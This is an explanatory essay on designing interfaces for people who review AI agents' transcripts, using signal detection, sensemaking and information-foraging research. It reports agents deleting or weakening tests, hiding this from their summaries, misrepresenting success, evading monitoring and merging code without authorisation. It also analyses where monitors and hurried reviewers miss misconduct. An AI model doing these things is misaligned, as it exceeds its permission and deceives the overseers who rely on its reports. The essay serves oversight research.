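# Designing AI oversight interfaces around how human reviewers make sense of evidence

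## What a reviewer of AI behaviour has to judge, and how judgments are scored

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. Much of this work is reading. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. It leaves a long record, from which a reviewer has to decide whether it behaved acceptably. There is far more text than anyone could read, so the reviewer works with an oversight interface, which is software that provides summaries, warnings, highlights and search boxes. Regulators rely heavily on reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk, but adds that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Reliability depends partly on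 how people gather information and fit it into a structure that answers their question. Researchers call this sensemaking, and they divide it into a loop of searching and a loop of explaining.

Suppose a coding agent has spent four hours moving a company's software to a new settings system. In its last message, the agent reports that the work is finished and that every test passes. A test is a small program that checks whether other code does what it should. Next to the message is a warning that the agent may have altered a test. The reviewer has five minutes to accept the work or send it back.

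A run is everything the agent did, from the instruction to the result. The transcript is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, results and any written reasoning. A reviewer can't read four hours of transcript in five minutes, so the interface shows a trace, which is an account of the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for the plans, descriptions of actions, summaries and screenshots that current systems display.

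The warning is a flag, a mark by software that an item may need human attention. It may well have come from an AI judge, a model that rates or labels the behaviour of another model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's own monitoring, which has four automatic layers below the human response. They run from probes of the model's internal activity through a model-based reviewer to automated investigation. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag from such a system means that the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. It also says that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

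### Three jobs that look alike

The reviewer in this case could be doing any of three jobs, and an interface that suits one may be poor for another.

The narrowest judgment is whether a single claim is true. If an agent reports that the tests pass, the reviewer has to check whether they do and whether they are the same tests as before. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a real example from Transluce, a research group that builds tools for studying AI behaviour. An agent told to update a set of tests reported them as converted, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning but left it out of its summary to the user. A reviewer who could jump from the claim to the changed file would be able to check the claim in a minute.

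Judging a run takes more than checking the final report, because a run can be unacceptable even if every sentence in the report is true. Zhang also found agents that merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. The report may give no sign of such an act, so the reviewer has to know what the agent was allowed to do and look for departures from it. The standard may also change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people change their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was still working.

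Reviewers may also have to find unknown problems across many runs, starting with neither a claim nor a flag. After the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents, investigators from the evaluation group METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need around fifty hours to read a million-token transcript. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, recount that the team handed much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a way to organise such a search, using software that turns a vague description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric and applies it to a large set of transcripts. Someone still has to think of the behaviour first. Sheahan (2026), in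 *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tries to avoid this requirement by having reasoning models look for signs of trouble in how users respond.

### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

When a reviewer judges a run as good or bad, the judgment has one of four outcomes. Calling a bad run bad is a hit, and calling it good is a miss. Calling a good run bad is a false alarm, and calling it good is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of bad runs called bad, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good runs called bad.

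Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s for tasks such as watching a radar screen, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI. The theory assumes that each run leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Bad runs produce more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer calls a run bad when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for curves of equal width:

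d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell good from bad. A positive c means the reviewer objects only when very suspicious.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and a human or AI reviewer has a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. The reviewer flags 65 of the 100 bad transcripts and 792 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 65 of the 857 flagged transcripts, or 7.6%, are bad. Most of the flags are wrong because good transcripts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The reviewer still discriminates decently, since z(65%) is 0.39 and z(8%) is −1.41, which makes d′ about 1.8 and c about 0.5.

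Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are bad, therefore matters as much as the quality of the detector, and it varies widely. Zhang found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success also in about 2%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, on one set of test tasks, two models reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and another model did so in half of its runs. With the hit and false-alarm rates of the example, 14% of alarms would be right at a prevalence of 2%, 54% at one in eight and 89% at a half. Prevalence may also be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which would make each remaining alarm less likely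 to be right.

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. The detector in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the researchers had planted an answer unsupported by any work, and 2 of 45 in which executed code had produced the answer. Those rates give a d′ of about 3.3. If 1% of runs had unsupported answers, more than four in five of its alarms would still be false.

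The flag in the opening case may be far worse than either, depending on what triggers it. Agents often change tests for good reasons. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a changed test file in 37% of 1,259 performance fixes by coding agents, and only 3 of those 472 fixes removed tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), where the task called for new tests, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. A narrower screen in that study found no added marker telling the computer to skip a test, and no case where the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. If a flag fires on any changed test file, and 37% of good runs contain one, then at a prevalence of 1% fewer than 3 alarms in 100 are correct, even if the flag catches every bad run. A flag for any changed test is therefore close to useless, but one that fires when an existing check has been removed and the original tests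 now fail would be worth the reviewer's five minutes.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest runs are in the test set. An agent that tried honestly and failed can leave a record that looks a lot like cheating, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports its AI judges' false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. A test set made up mainly of honest successes would make any judge look better than it is.

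### Why accuracy is a poor guide to design

Suppose the 65% and 8% now describe human reviewers using a plain display, which could be replaced by either of two hypothetical displays. The first puts the decisive evidence where reviewers can see it, which raises d′ to 2.5. The second presents every run in a tidy, reassuring summary. Reviewers who use it are no better at telling good runs from bad ones, but they say "fine" more often, so c rises to 1.0.

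| Display | Bad runs caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | d′ | c | Alarms that are right | All judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65 | 792 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.6% | 91.7% |
| Clearer evidence | 77 | 386 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Reassuring summary | 46 | 287 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 13.8% | 96.6% |

The reassuring summary has the best accuracy of the three, and it lets through more than half of the bad runs. A team that tested these displays on accuracy alone would ship the wrong one. (Calling every run fine would score 99%.)

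A similar split has appeared in an experiment with people. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 participants judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI help, and others saw an AI's recommendation, alone or with additional material. One group could explore the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but in all three designs with a recommendation, people used a looser criterion, accepting a theme on less evidence than people without AI did. Each person judged only twenty puzzles, which is few for estimating d′, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. Word puzzles also do not show whether a recommendation in a review tool would push people towards accusing agents or excusing them.

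A shift in the criterion is not an error in itself. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) restates the classical result that the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. In the worked example, a c of 0.5 is the right setting if a miss is about 40 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the two were equally harmful, the best c would be about 2.6, and the reviewer would catch roughly 5 of the 100 bad runs. The same work shows that a person should use a lower threshold for items on which a detector has raised an alert, because those items are more likely to be bad. Designers should worry when the layout shifts the criterion even though neither the harms nor the odds have changed. Low sensitivity is a separate problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces and too little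 time among the things that stop people from detecting the relevant cues.

### Reliance, confidence and time

When an AI judge has already given a verdict, the reviewer also has to judge whether that verdict is right. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong and the reviewer would have done better alone. Underreliance means rejecting an AI's answer when it is right and the reviewer's own is wrong.

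Researchers count these in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two definitions in about equal use, with a third in two studies. The older one counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. If a reviewer wrongly thinks the changed test is harmless and the AI judge agrees, that counts as overreliance, even though the AI didn't change the reviewer's mind. The stricter definition covers only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. It yields two rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses: how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Ideally both are 100%.

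The stricter definition is better, but it requires people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Most of the 22 experiments worked that way, whereas in everyday review people usually see the flag first. Someone who has already committed to an answer may treat advice quite differently from someone who has not.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. If adopting right advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.4. People mostly stuck to their first answer and were poor at telling when they shouldn't. These two failings have different remedies, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*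 (2024) proposes a way to measure the loss from each.

Reviewers' confidence and speed need to be measured separately from their accuracy. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often reviewers are right, so that, for example, about 80% of the judgments made with 80% confidence turn out right. Calibration matters because a confident reviewer closes the case, while an unsure one may ask a colleague or open the transcript. A display that halves review time at equal sensitivity is also an improvement. Accuracy, calibration and speed may not improve together. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface, participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given only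 a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle, against 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

### What each kind of study can establish

Observers who sit with analysts and ask them to think aloud learn what people do with evidence, including habits that no experimenter would have thought to test. Without a comparison group, they cannot show that a tool caused any of this behaviour. Mathematical models of search specify exactly what an ideal searcher would do under stated assumptions, but data is needed to tell whether a tired reviewer behaves that way. Measurements of a tool alone, such as the 36 of 38 above, don't show what people do with its output.

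Controlled experiments assign people to displays at random, so they can show that a display changed people's judgments. But they are often unrealistic; of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI. User studies of agent interfaces are closer to the real task but tend to be small. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve participants, which is enough to expose a confusing screen but too few to rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction.

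In experiments with planted defects, the experimenter knows where every bad item is and can count the misses. But planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they are usually far more common than defects are in real work, which affects how hard people look. Records of everyday review have real stakes and real prevalence, but they don't show which of the runs that reviewers approved were bad.

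## What observation of analysts found

Long before there were AI agents to review, researchers studied people working through more documents than they could read. Most were intelligence analysts, but the model that later work built on came from a study of people writing a training course. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) describes a team at Xerox that had to produce one general course on laser printing from the manuals and engineering documents for 21 printers, which ran to between 300 and 6,000 pages per printer.

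The team needed a standard form for recording each printer. Its first form could not capture differences in how the printers operated, and a later one allowed two people to describe the same printer in quite different ways. A lead group spent two months designing and testing forms, and three groups then spent five months filling them in. A program then sorted the entries into clusters of similar parts and functions, which became the course's topics.

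Russell and colleagues call such a form a representation. They define sensemaking as searching for a good representation and putting data into it. They use "residue" for whatever does not fit, including both facts that the form has no place for and parts of the form that stay empty. Residue leads people to split a category, merge two or add a new one, and then go back over the data.

The paper's other idea is that costs decide which of these operations people attempt. It adds up the cost of finding a representation, finding the data, encoding the data and doing the final task. In the printer case, extracting and encoding data took more than 75% of the whole project, so a faster search engine alone would have saved little. A saving on one step also tends to go into more work on another. Once software did the clustering, the designers compared two to three times as many properties of each printer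 as before, and with a similar tool for ordering topics they tried about ten times as many sequences. (The paper also borrows equations from the study of foraging animals, which describe how long to spend on each source.)

Building a careful structure is worthwhile only if there is enough time left to use it. When a deadline is near, people do better with a crude manual method. A reviewer who has five minutes for a four-hour run has far too little time to justify designing a table of evidence, and will probably skim. An interface can supply the table ready-made, so the reviewer doesn't have to design one. But a ready-made table has only the columns its designer thought of, and if the reviewer can't add one, the table has no place for evidence that doesn't fit.

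Russell and colleagues report that every case they studied followed the same loop, including a ten-week study of a new technology and a business analyst's monthly newsletter. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the same researchers devised the loop and drew the diagrams of the cases, and it is hard to say what way of working would not have fit.

### One suspicious run, stage by stage

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who had both worked on the Xerox study, published a more detailed model of intelligence analysis in 2005. They drew on analysts' think-aloud accounts and on cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for uncovering how experts think. The model calls the loop of searching the "foraging loop" and the loop of explaining the "sensemaking loop", according to Rojo's lecture slides, which share the paper's title, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*.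 *How can Visual Analytics Assist Investigative Analysis?*, by Kang, Görg and Stasko, describes the stages in between, which have names such as "shoebox".

We can apply them to the flagged coding run from the opening case. Suppose one test checked that the company's software refuses to start when a password is missing, and the agent rewrote the test to check only that the software starts.

The raw sources are the transcript, the files before and after the run, and the instruction. The reviewer searches for every step in which the agent touched a test file and finds forty. These go into the shoebox, a pile of material that may be relevant. From the shoebox, the reviewer copies out the old test, the new test and a remark by the agent that the old test was out of date. These snippets are the evidence file. The reviewer then arranges them in a schema, such as a table with a row for each changed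 test and columns for what it checked before, what it checks now and the reason the agent gave.

From the table, the reviewer can form hypotheses. The new settings system may supply a password automatically, so that the old test no longer made sense, or the agent may have weakened the old test because it could not get it to pass. The last stage is the presentation, here a decision to accept the work or send it back, with reasons.

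Analysts also move through the stages in the other direction. If the agent weakened the test because its code could not pass, the old test should fail on the new code. To check this, the reviewer goes back to the transcript to find the last time the agent ran the old test, and if there is no such run, the reviewer has to run it. In the process, the reviewer may notice that the agent also edited a script that publishes software to customers, which the table has no column for. Adding a column for whether the agent had permission changes the reviewer's job from checking a claim about tests to judging the whole run.

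Pirolli and Card used the model to look for leverage points, places where technology might help most. Rojo lists seven. Four concern foraging:

- combining a quick, rough pass over everything with close reading of a small part
- making it cheaper to scan for relevant names and numbers, for instance with highlighting or automatic summaries
- making it cheaper to switch attention when something unexpected turns up
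- making follow-up searches cheaper

The other three proposals concern explanation. A display can hold more evidence and more hypotheses than a person can keep in mind. A tool can also widen the range of hypotheses people consider, and it can direct their attention to evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses or fits none of them. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a pencil-and-paper procedure, is meant to do the last of these. All seven proposals come from a preliminary analysis, so implementing one in a product does not show that the product works.

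### Frames decide what counts as evidence

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, argues in his Data-Frame Theory that people fit data into a frame and fit a frame around the data at the same time. A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story or a map, that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. Klein therefore rejects the order that the stages suggest, with evidence first and explanation later.

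A reviewer who sees the flag first may start with the frame "this agent tampered with a test", while one who reads the agent's final report first may start with "this was a routine migration". Both then read the agent's remark that the old test was out of date. It looks like a cover story to the first reviewer and an ordinary programmer's note to the second.

In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) distinguish six things people do with frames. They elaborate a frame by adding detail, and they question it when something does not fit. They may then preserve the frame by explaining the misfit away, compare it with a rival, or replace it. If they have no frame that works, they may look for a new one. Preserving a frame can be the right response, since data that does not fit is sometimes wrong, but it can also keep people wrong for a long time. Sieck and colleagues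 also propose that the first one or two key pieces of information act as anchors. These influence which frame a person adopts, and the frame then guides what the person looks for. If that is right, a designer who decides what appears at the top of the screen also influences what the reviewer searches for afterwards.

The evidence behind the account comes from interviews, collected incidents and some small tests. In one test, twelve army specialists, six of them experts, read situation reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia one at a time. Over about a dozen reports, for example, a neglected sewage problem in a refugee camp turned into a cholera outbreak. Everyone looked for connections between reports, including irrelevant ones the researchers had mixed in. Experts found more connections and were more likely to question the quality of the data, whereas novices tended to accept it without question.

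The researchers later recoded the comments of eleven participants. Elaborating a frame made up 64% of the experts' sensemaking remarks and 61% of the novices', questioning made up 32% and 37%, and comparing one explanation with another made up 5% and 2%. People may compare explanations silently, and the data was too coarse to separate all six activities. But if the figures are roughly right, designers can't rely on even an expert to weigh an innocent explanation against a guilty one unprompted.

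Sieck and colleagues give more weight to another result, that experts finish working out what is happening before they propose what to do, while novices mix the two. The study had eleven participants and the difference had a p-value of about 0.10, so this is only a lead worth following up.

### Ten analysts and a lost rocket

The closest parallel to reviewing an unfamiliar run under time pressure is a simulation from the late 1990s, described in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999). Patterson, Roth and Woods ran it because staff cuts were changing how organisations coped with too much data. Organisations had long had each person watch one part of the data continuously, but the cuts were pushing them to call in experts only when something went wrong. Analysts therefore increasingly had to answer urgent questions on subjects they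 did not know well, much as a reviewer does when opening a flagged transcript for the first time.

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, gave ten professional analysts about 2,000 documents on the 1996 explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket. The analysts had 7 to 30 years of experience, but none had followed this rocket. They could search by keyword, browse titles and dates, and paste text into notes. Each had to give a short spoken briefing on what had happened, why, and with what consequences. The researchers had identified nine documents as especially informative. They excluded two analysts from the results because one investigated the wrong failure and the other would not continue without a printer.

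The other eight analysts all typed a query, narrowed the results with more terms or dates until the list looked manageable, and opened the documents that seemed promising. One began with 725 hits, cut them to 419 by date, opened 28 and relied on 3. Across the group, the final lists held 22 to 419 documents. Analysts opened 4 to 29 of these and based their briefings on 1 to 4.

All the analysts missed some of the nine best documents without knowing it. Search was only part of the problem, because in six of the eight cases the analyst's final search results contained at least six of the nine. One analyst had eight of them in a list of 194 and opened twelve documents, none of which were among the eight. Titles and dates were a poor guide to quality. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little information, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software", from four days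 later, was one of the best documents in the collection. A reviewer choosing which agent steps to inspect would have even less information from labels such as "edited file" and "ran tests".

Some analysts said aloud that they ought to run another search for something specific, and then did not. Each new query erased the record of which documents they had opened and marked, and also their window arrangement. The software made a second search burdensome, so people did without one, as Russell and colleagues' account would predict.

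Four analysts based their briefings on at least one of the nine best documents, and four did not. The first group spent 78 minutes on average and read 22 documents, compared with 32 minutes and 7 documents for the second. The first group made no inaccurate statements, while three analysts in the second made six between them. Patterson and colleagues examined nine other explanations, including search skill and knowledge of the subject, and concluded that persistence fitted best. They may be right, but the analysts chose when to stop. Careful people may both read longer and make fewer mistakes, in which case requiring hasty reviewers to spend more time might achieve little.

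### Three ways to get a fact wrong

The inaccurate statements had three sources, and each has a counterpart in agent review.

Some errors came from assumptions that are normally safe. One analyst said that insurance would cover the satellites on board. Satellites often are insured, but these were one-off scientific craft on the first flight of a new rocket, and they were uninsured. Nothing the analyst had read contradicted the assumption. A reviewer might similarly assume that a company's tests run automatically after every change.

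Other errors came from documents that were wrong. Two analysts read the same two conflicting accounts of why the rocket had swivelled. One was thinking about something else when reading the second account, gave no sign of noticing the conflict, and repeated the wrong account. The other noticed the conflict and chose the correct account because it was more recent, untranslated and from a more authoritative source. The screen showed only one report at a time, and even this analyst overlooked a third document, already opened, that would have settled the matter.

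The third source of error was information that had once been correct. After the explosion, a scientist said that the satellite project was over, and an analyst reported this as fact. Seven months later the plan was to rebuild all four satellites, but the analyst never opened a document describing the new plan. The same error can occur when someone reviews an agent run. If every test passed in the second hour and the agent then changed the code for two more hours, the transcript's record of the test results is accurate but no longer describes the finished work.

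Patterson and colleagues think that checking each fact against two independent, authoritative sources would probably prevent the first two kinds of error but not the third. Analysts knew how to do such checks, and normally did them by printing documents and marking them with highlighter pens, theme by theme, but they skipped or cut down this work when short of time. Some also counted two reports as confirming each other when both came from the same source. Reviewers of an AI agent can easily make the same mistake, because the agent's plan, running commentary and final summary can all repeat one error.

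The analysts mostly spent their effort deciding which writer to believe, because the documents already contained other people's explanations. The researchers had expected them to gather observations and work out which hypothesis explained those observations best, but they saw little of this. An interface that shows a reviewer summaries and an AI judge's verdict creates the same situation, so the reviewer needs to know where each statement came from and be able to open the step it is based on.

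### Work that does not come in stages

Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, watched three teams for ten weeks each, whereas a simulation lasts an afternoon. The fourteen team members were students at Mercyhurst College who were about to become professional analysts, and they worked on real questions, mostly for outside clients. One team studied 117 past crimes to find signs that an employee of a defence department might become a threat.

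Kang and Stasko name four components of the work: building a conceptual model of the question, collecting information, analysing it, and producing the report. The teams did all four nearly all the time. One team kept revising its conceptual model until the seventh week. Collection continued into the ninth week, and a new source came in ten days before a deadline. Team members drafted conclusions early and discarded some when new information contradicted them.

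On this basis, Kang and Stasko criticise Pirolli and Card's model for implying separate stages, even though it allows for jumps and loops. They say it describes how information changes form better than it describes how people work. At any moment a team might have a polished report on one subtopic, a half-filled table on another and a heap of unread documents on a third. Tools built for a single stage therefore fitted badly into the teams' work. One interviewee wanted to be able to jump from two-thirds of the way through to a finished report if the deadline moved to the next day.

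The teams' instructor added that analysts seldom write down their conceptual model, although it influences their judgments far more than the data does. If so, two reviewers could disagree about a run because they have different ideas of what the agent was allowed to do, and never discover that this was why. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) accommodates this by dividing the schema of earlier models into a tacit part and an explicit part.

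Kang, Görg and Stasko saw similar variety in people working alone. Some participants took notes, organised them and then formed a hypothesis, much as the model describes. Others organised as they read and skipped the evidence file, and a few began with a hypothesis and arranged the evidence around it at the end. All those who did well had put considerable effort into organising what they found. Copying out facts without organising them did not seem to help. Several participants said that the answer sheet, which had tables for people, places and events, had helped them think, although it was meant only to collect their answers.

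The staged model is still useful as a checklist of what a reviewer needs at some point, but it is a poor guide to the order of the screens. An interface that makes people finish collecting evidence before they can write down a suspicion would hinder most of the people in these studies.

### Did the better display help?

The same sixteen graduate students took part in one of the first attempts to compare such tools directly. Kang and colleagues studied Jigsaw, which their team had built. It shows the documents in a collection alongside the people, places and organisations that appear in them, and draws the connections. Each student had 90 minutes to find a terrorist plot hidden in 50 short reports, 23 of which contained useful information.

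Four students worked on paper and four used ordinary desktop search. Another four used Entity, a cut-down version of Jigsaw that only highlighted names and searched text, and the last four used the full system. Two outside raters marked the answers without knowing whose they were. The researchers also identified four strategies from the videos and logs. Some students skimmed everything and then returned to what looked important, and some read every report closely from the start. Others searched for words such as "terrorist", and others read a few reports until they found a clue and then followed it. The table gives each student's score out of 100.

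| Strategy | Paper | Desktop search | Entity | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all, then select | 23, 65, 87 | 62, 67 | – | 75 |
| Read closely from the start | 24 | 29 | 52 | – |
| Search for keywords | – | – | 15, 29 | 58 |
| Find a clue and follow it | – | 42 | 81 | 90, 95 |
| Average | 49.8 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 79.6 |

The Jigsaw group did far better on average. Kang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, but if the displays made no difference, four people drawn at random from the sixteen would rank this high only about 2% of the time. However, the Jigsaw group had also watched a training video three days earlier and received another half hour of training on the day, so the display may not explain the result. The training did not cover the plot, but it may have taught them ways of exploring a collection or made them more motivated. Three of the four asked to continue after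 the 90 minutes were up.

The effect of strategy is also hard to separate from the effect of the display. Following a clue had the highest average, 77 against 63 for skimming first, but half of the people who followed a clue were using Jigsaw. Without the Jigsaw users, the averages are 62 and 61. Either Jigsaw makes clue-following work, or two able students happened to get Jigsaw, and there is no way to tell which from this study.

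The Entity group's results are a reason for caution about one of the leverage points, faster scanning. Highlighting names seemed to help people scan faster, and members of this group ran an average of 58.5 searches each, compared with about 23 for people using desktop search. Yet the group had the lowest average score of the four groups. One member started from "Al-Qaeda", was still searching for irrelevant terms after an hour, and scored 15. Four people are too few to show that highlighting does harm, but the results do show that people can search more and scan faster without getting closer to the answer. A team testing a review tool therefore shouldn't take quick, busy use as a sign of good judgment.

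There are also reasons to doubt that the scores would carry over to agent review. Ten of the sixteen students looked at every report, which nobody can do with a transcript of several million tokens. The students also assumed that everything they read was true. Professional analysts don't assume this, and neither should someone reviewing an agent's own account of its work.

Neither Patterson and colleagues' simulation nor Kang and Stasko's field study compared tools, so neither can show that a display helped. The instructor in the field study also rated all three teams' projects among the best tenth of the previous eight years, so the study can't show whether weaker teams worked differently. The Jigsaw evaluation did compare tools, but with too few people. Scores within its groups had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so an experiment would need roughly 95 people per display to have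 an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

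## The mathematics of searching for evidence

Four of the eight analysts who investigated the Ariane explosion stopped after about half an hour on average, and those four made all the mistakes. Observing them could not show how long they should have continued, because that depends on what they would have gained from reading more and what else they could have done with the time. Information foraging theory quantifies both. Pirolli and Card developed it at Xerox in the 1990s, before they described the stages of intelligence analysis, and the "foraging" in "foraging loop" comes from it.

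Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, borrowed their mathematics from biologists who study which foraging strategies bring an animal the most energy for its time. Information comes in clumps, such as documents, folders and websites, much as berries grow on separate bushes. Biologists call these clumps patches. Pirolli and Card compare a person running searches to a wolf hunting, and a person who sets up a filter to a spider with a web. A reviewer working through a queue of flags is closer to the spider. Their models describe the best strategy, but Pirolli and Card don't claim that people calculate it, and people may settle for one that is good enough.

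The fullest statement of the theory is by Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*. Its central quantity is the rate of gain:

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the total value gained, T_between is the time spent moving between patches, and T_within is the time spent inside them. For a reviewer, a patch could be a transcript and G the number of findings. T_between would then include closing one case, opening the next and working out what the agent was supposed to do.

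*Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a report for Canada's defence department, gives the rate of information gain as g / (t_B + t_W), where t_B is the average time in minutes to reach a patch, t_W is the average time to read it, and g is its average yield. Cutting t_B raises the rate, but never above g / t_W, the yield per minute of reading. Faster navigation therefore won't help reviewers much if they learn little from what they read.

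### When to leave a transcript

Findings usually come more slowly the longer someone reads, partly because later ones repeat earlier ones. Under the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, an animal facing such diminishing returns should leave a patch of food when its current yield falls to the average rate for the whole trip, including travel, because staying longer would yield less than that average. The farther apart the patches are, the longer the animal should stay in each.

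Suppose that after t minutes a reviewer has seen a share 1 − e^(−t/4) of the findings in a transcript. That is 22% after one minute, 63% after four and 92% after ten. The current yield is ¼e^(−t/4), so the best time to leave satisfies

¼e^(−t/4) = (1 − e^(−t/4)) / (t_B + t)

If switching transcripts takes two minutes, the optimal time to spend on each one is about 3.4 minutes. If switching takes 30 seconds, it is about 1.8 minutes. The table assumes that each transcript contains ten findings and that there is always another transcript to read. Its last two rows show a reviewer who switches quickly but doesn't spend less time on each transcript, and a display that doubles reading speed instead of making switching faster.

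| Situation | Minutes in each transcript | Share of findings seen | Transcripts per hour | Findings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching takes 2 minutes | 3.4 | 58% | 11 | 64 |
| Switching takes 30 seconds | 1.8 | 37% | 26 | 95 |
| Switching takes 30 seconds, same stay as before | 3.4 | 58% | 15 | 88 |
| Switching takes 2 minutes, reading is twice as fast | 2.3 | 68% | 14 | 95 |

Faster switching raises findings per hour by about half, but the reviewer misses 63% of what is in each transcript instead of 42%. Most of the gain doesn't depend on reading less, since a reviewer who still spends 3.4 minutes on each transcript gets 88 findings an hour, and leaving earlier adds only seven more. Doubling the reading speed gives as many findings per hour as faster switching, and the reviewer sees more of each transcript than before. On these assumptions, a team that can make only one improvement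 should make transcripts easier to read.

The order of the evidence also affects how long a reviewer should spend on it. Pirolli and Card's 1995 example was Scatter/Gather, a program that grouped a large document collection into clusters and listed the titles in each. Relevant titles were scattered through the list, so a user found them at a steady rate and had no reason to stop halfway. Pirolli and Card calculated that sorting the titles by relevance would raise the overall rate of gain and shorten the optimal time to spend on each list. A trace that shows the most suspicious steps first should have the same effect, because the reviewer learns more in the first minute and then has more reason to move on.

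### When more findings per hour means worse oversight

Following the theorem maximises findings per minute when transcripts never run out and all findings are worth the same. These assumptions roughly fit a reviewer looking for unknown kinds of problem across thousands of runs, but they fit much less well when a reviewer has to judge particular runs.

Suppose a reviewer has an hour to examine 11 transcripts, and nothing else is waiting. If switching between transcripts takes two minutes, the reviewer can read each for about 3.5 minutes and see 58% of the findings. If switching then drops to 30 seconds and the reviewer starts leaving each transcript after 1.8 minutes, they finish in 26 minutes but see only 37%. Using the whole hour would allow five minutes per transcript and raise the share to 71%. The faster software therefore helps only if the reviewer spends the saved time reading.

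A reviewer can reject a run after one serious finding, but can approve it only after searching hard enough to believe there is nothing to find. Suppose each bad run contains one decisive problem, and the curve gives the chance of having found it by minute t. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, 7.6% of the flagged runs were bad. If a reviewer reads a flagged run for 1.8 minutes and finds nothing, the chance that it is bad is still 4.9%. That chance falls to 2.3% after five minutes and 1% after 8.4 minutes. Switching time does not appear in this calculation, so an interface that makes switching faster gives no reason to approve a run sooner.

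The curve's shape also implies that the reviewer always finds the easy evidence first, since it rises fastest at the start. But some misconduct can be seen only by connecting distant steps, such as a check that failed in the second hour and an edit to that check in the fourth. If making the connection takes at least three minutes, a reviewer who leaves every transcript after 1.8 minutes will never make it, however many transcripts they open. Their count of findings per hour could still look excellent, because they would keep finding minor problems.

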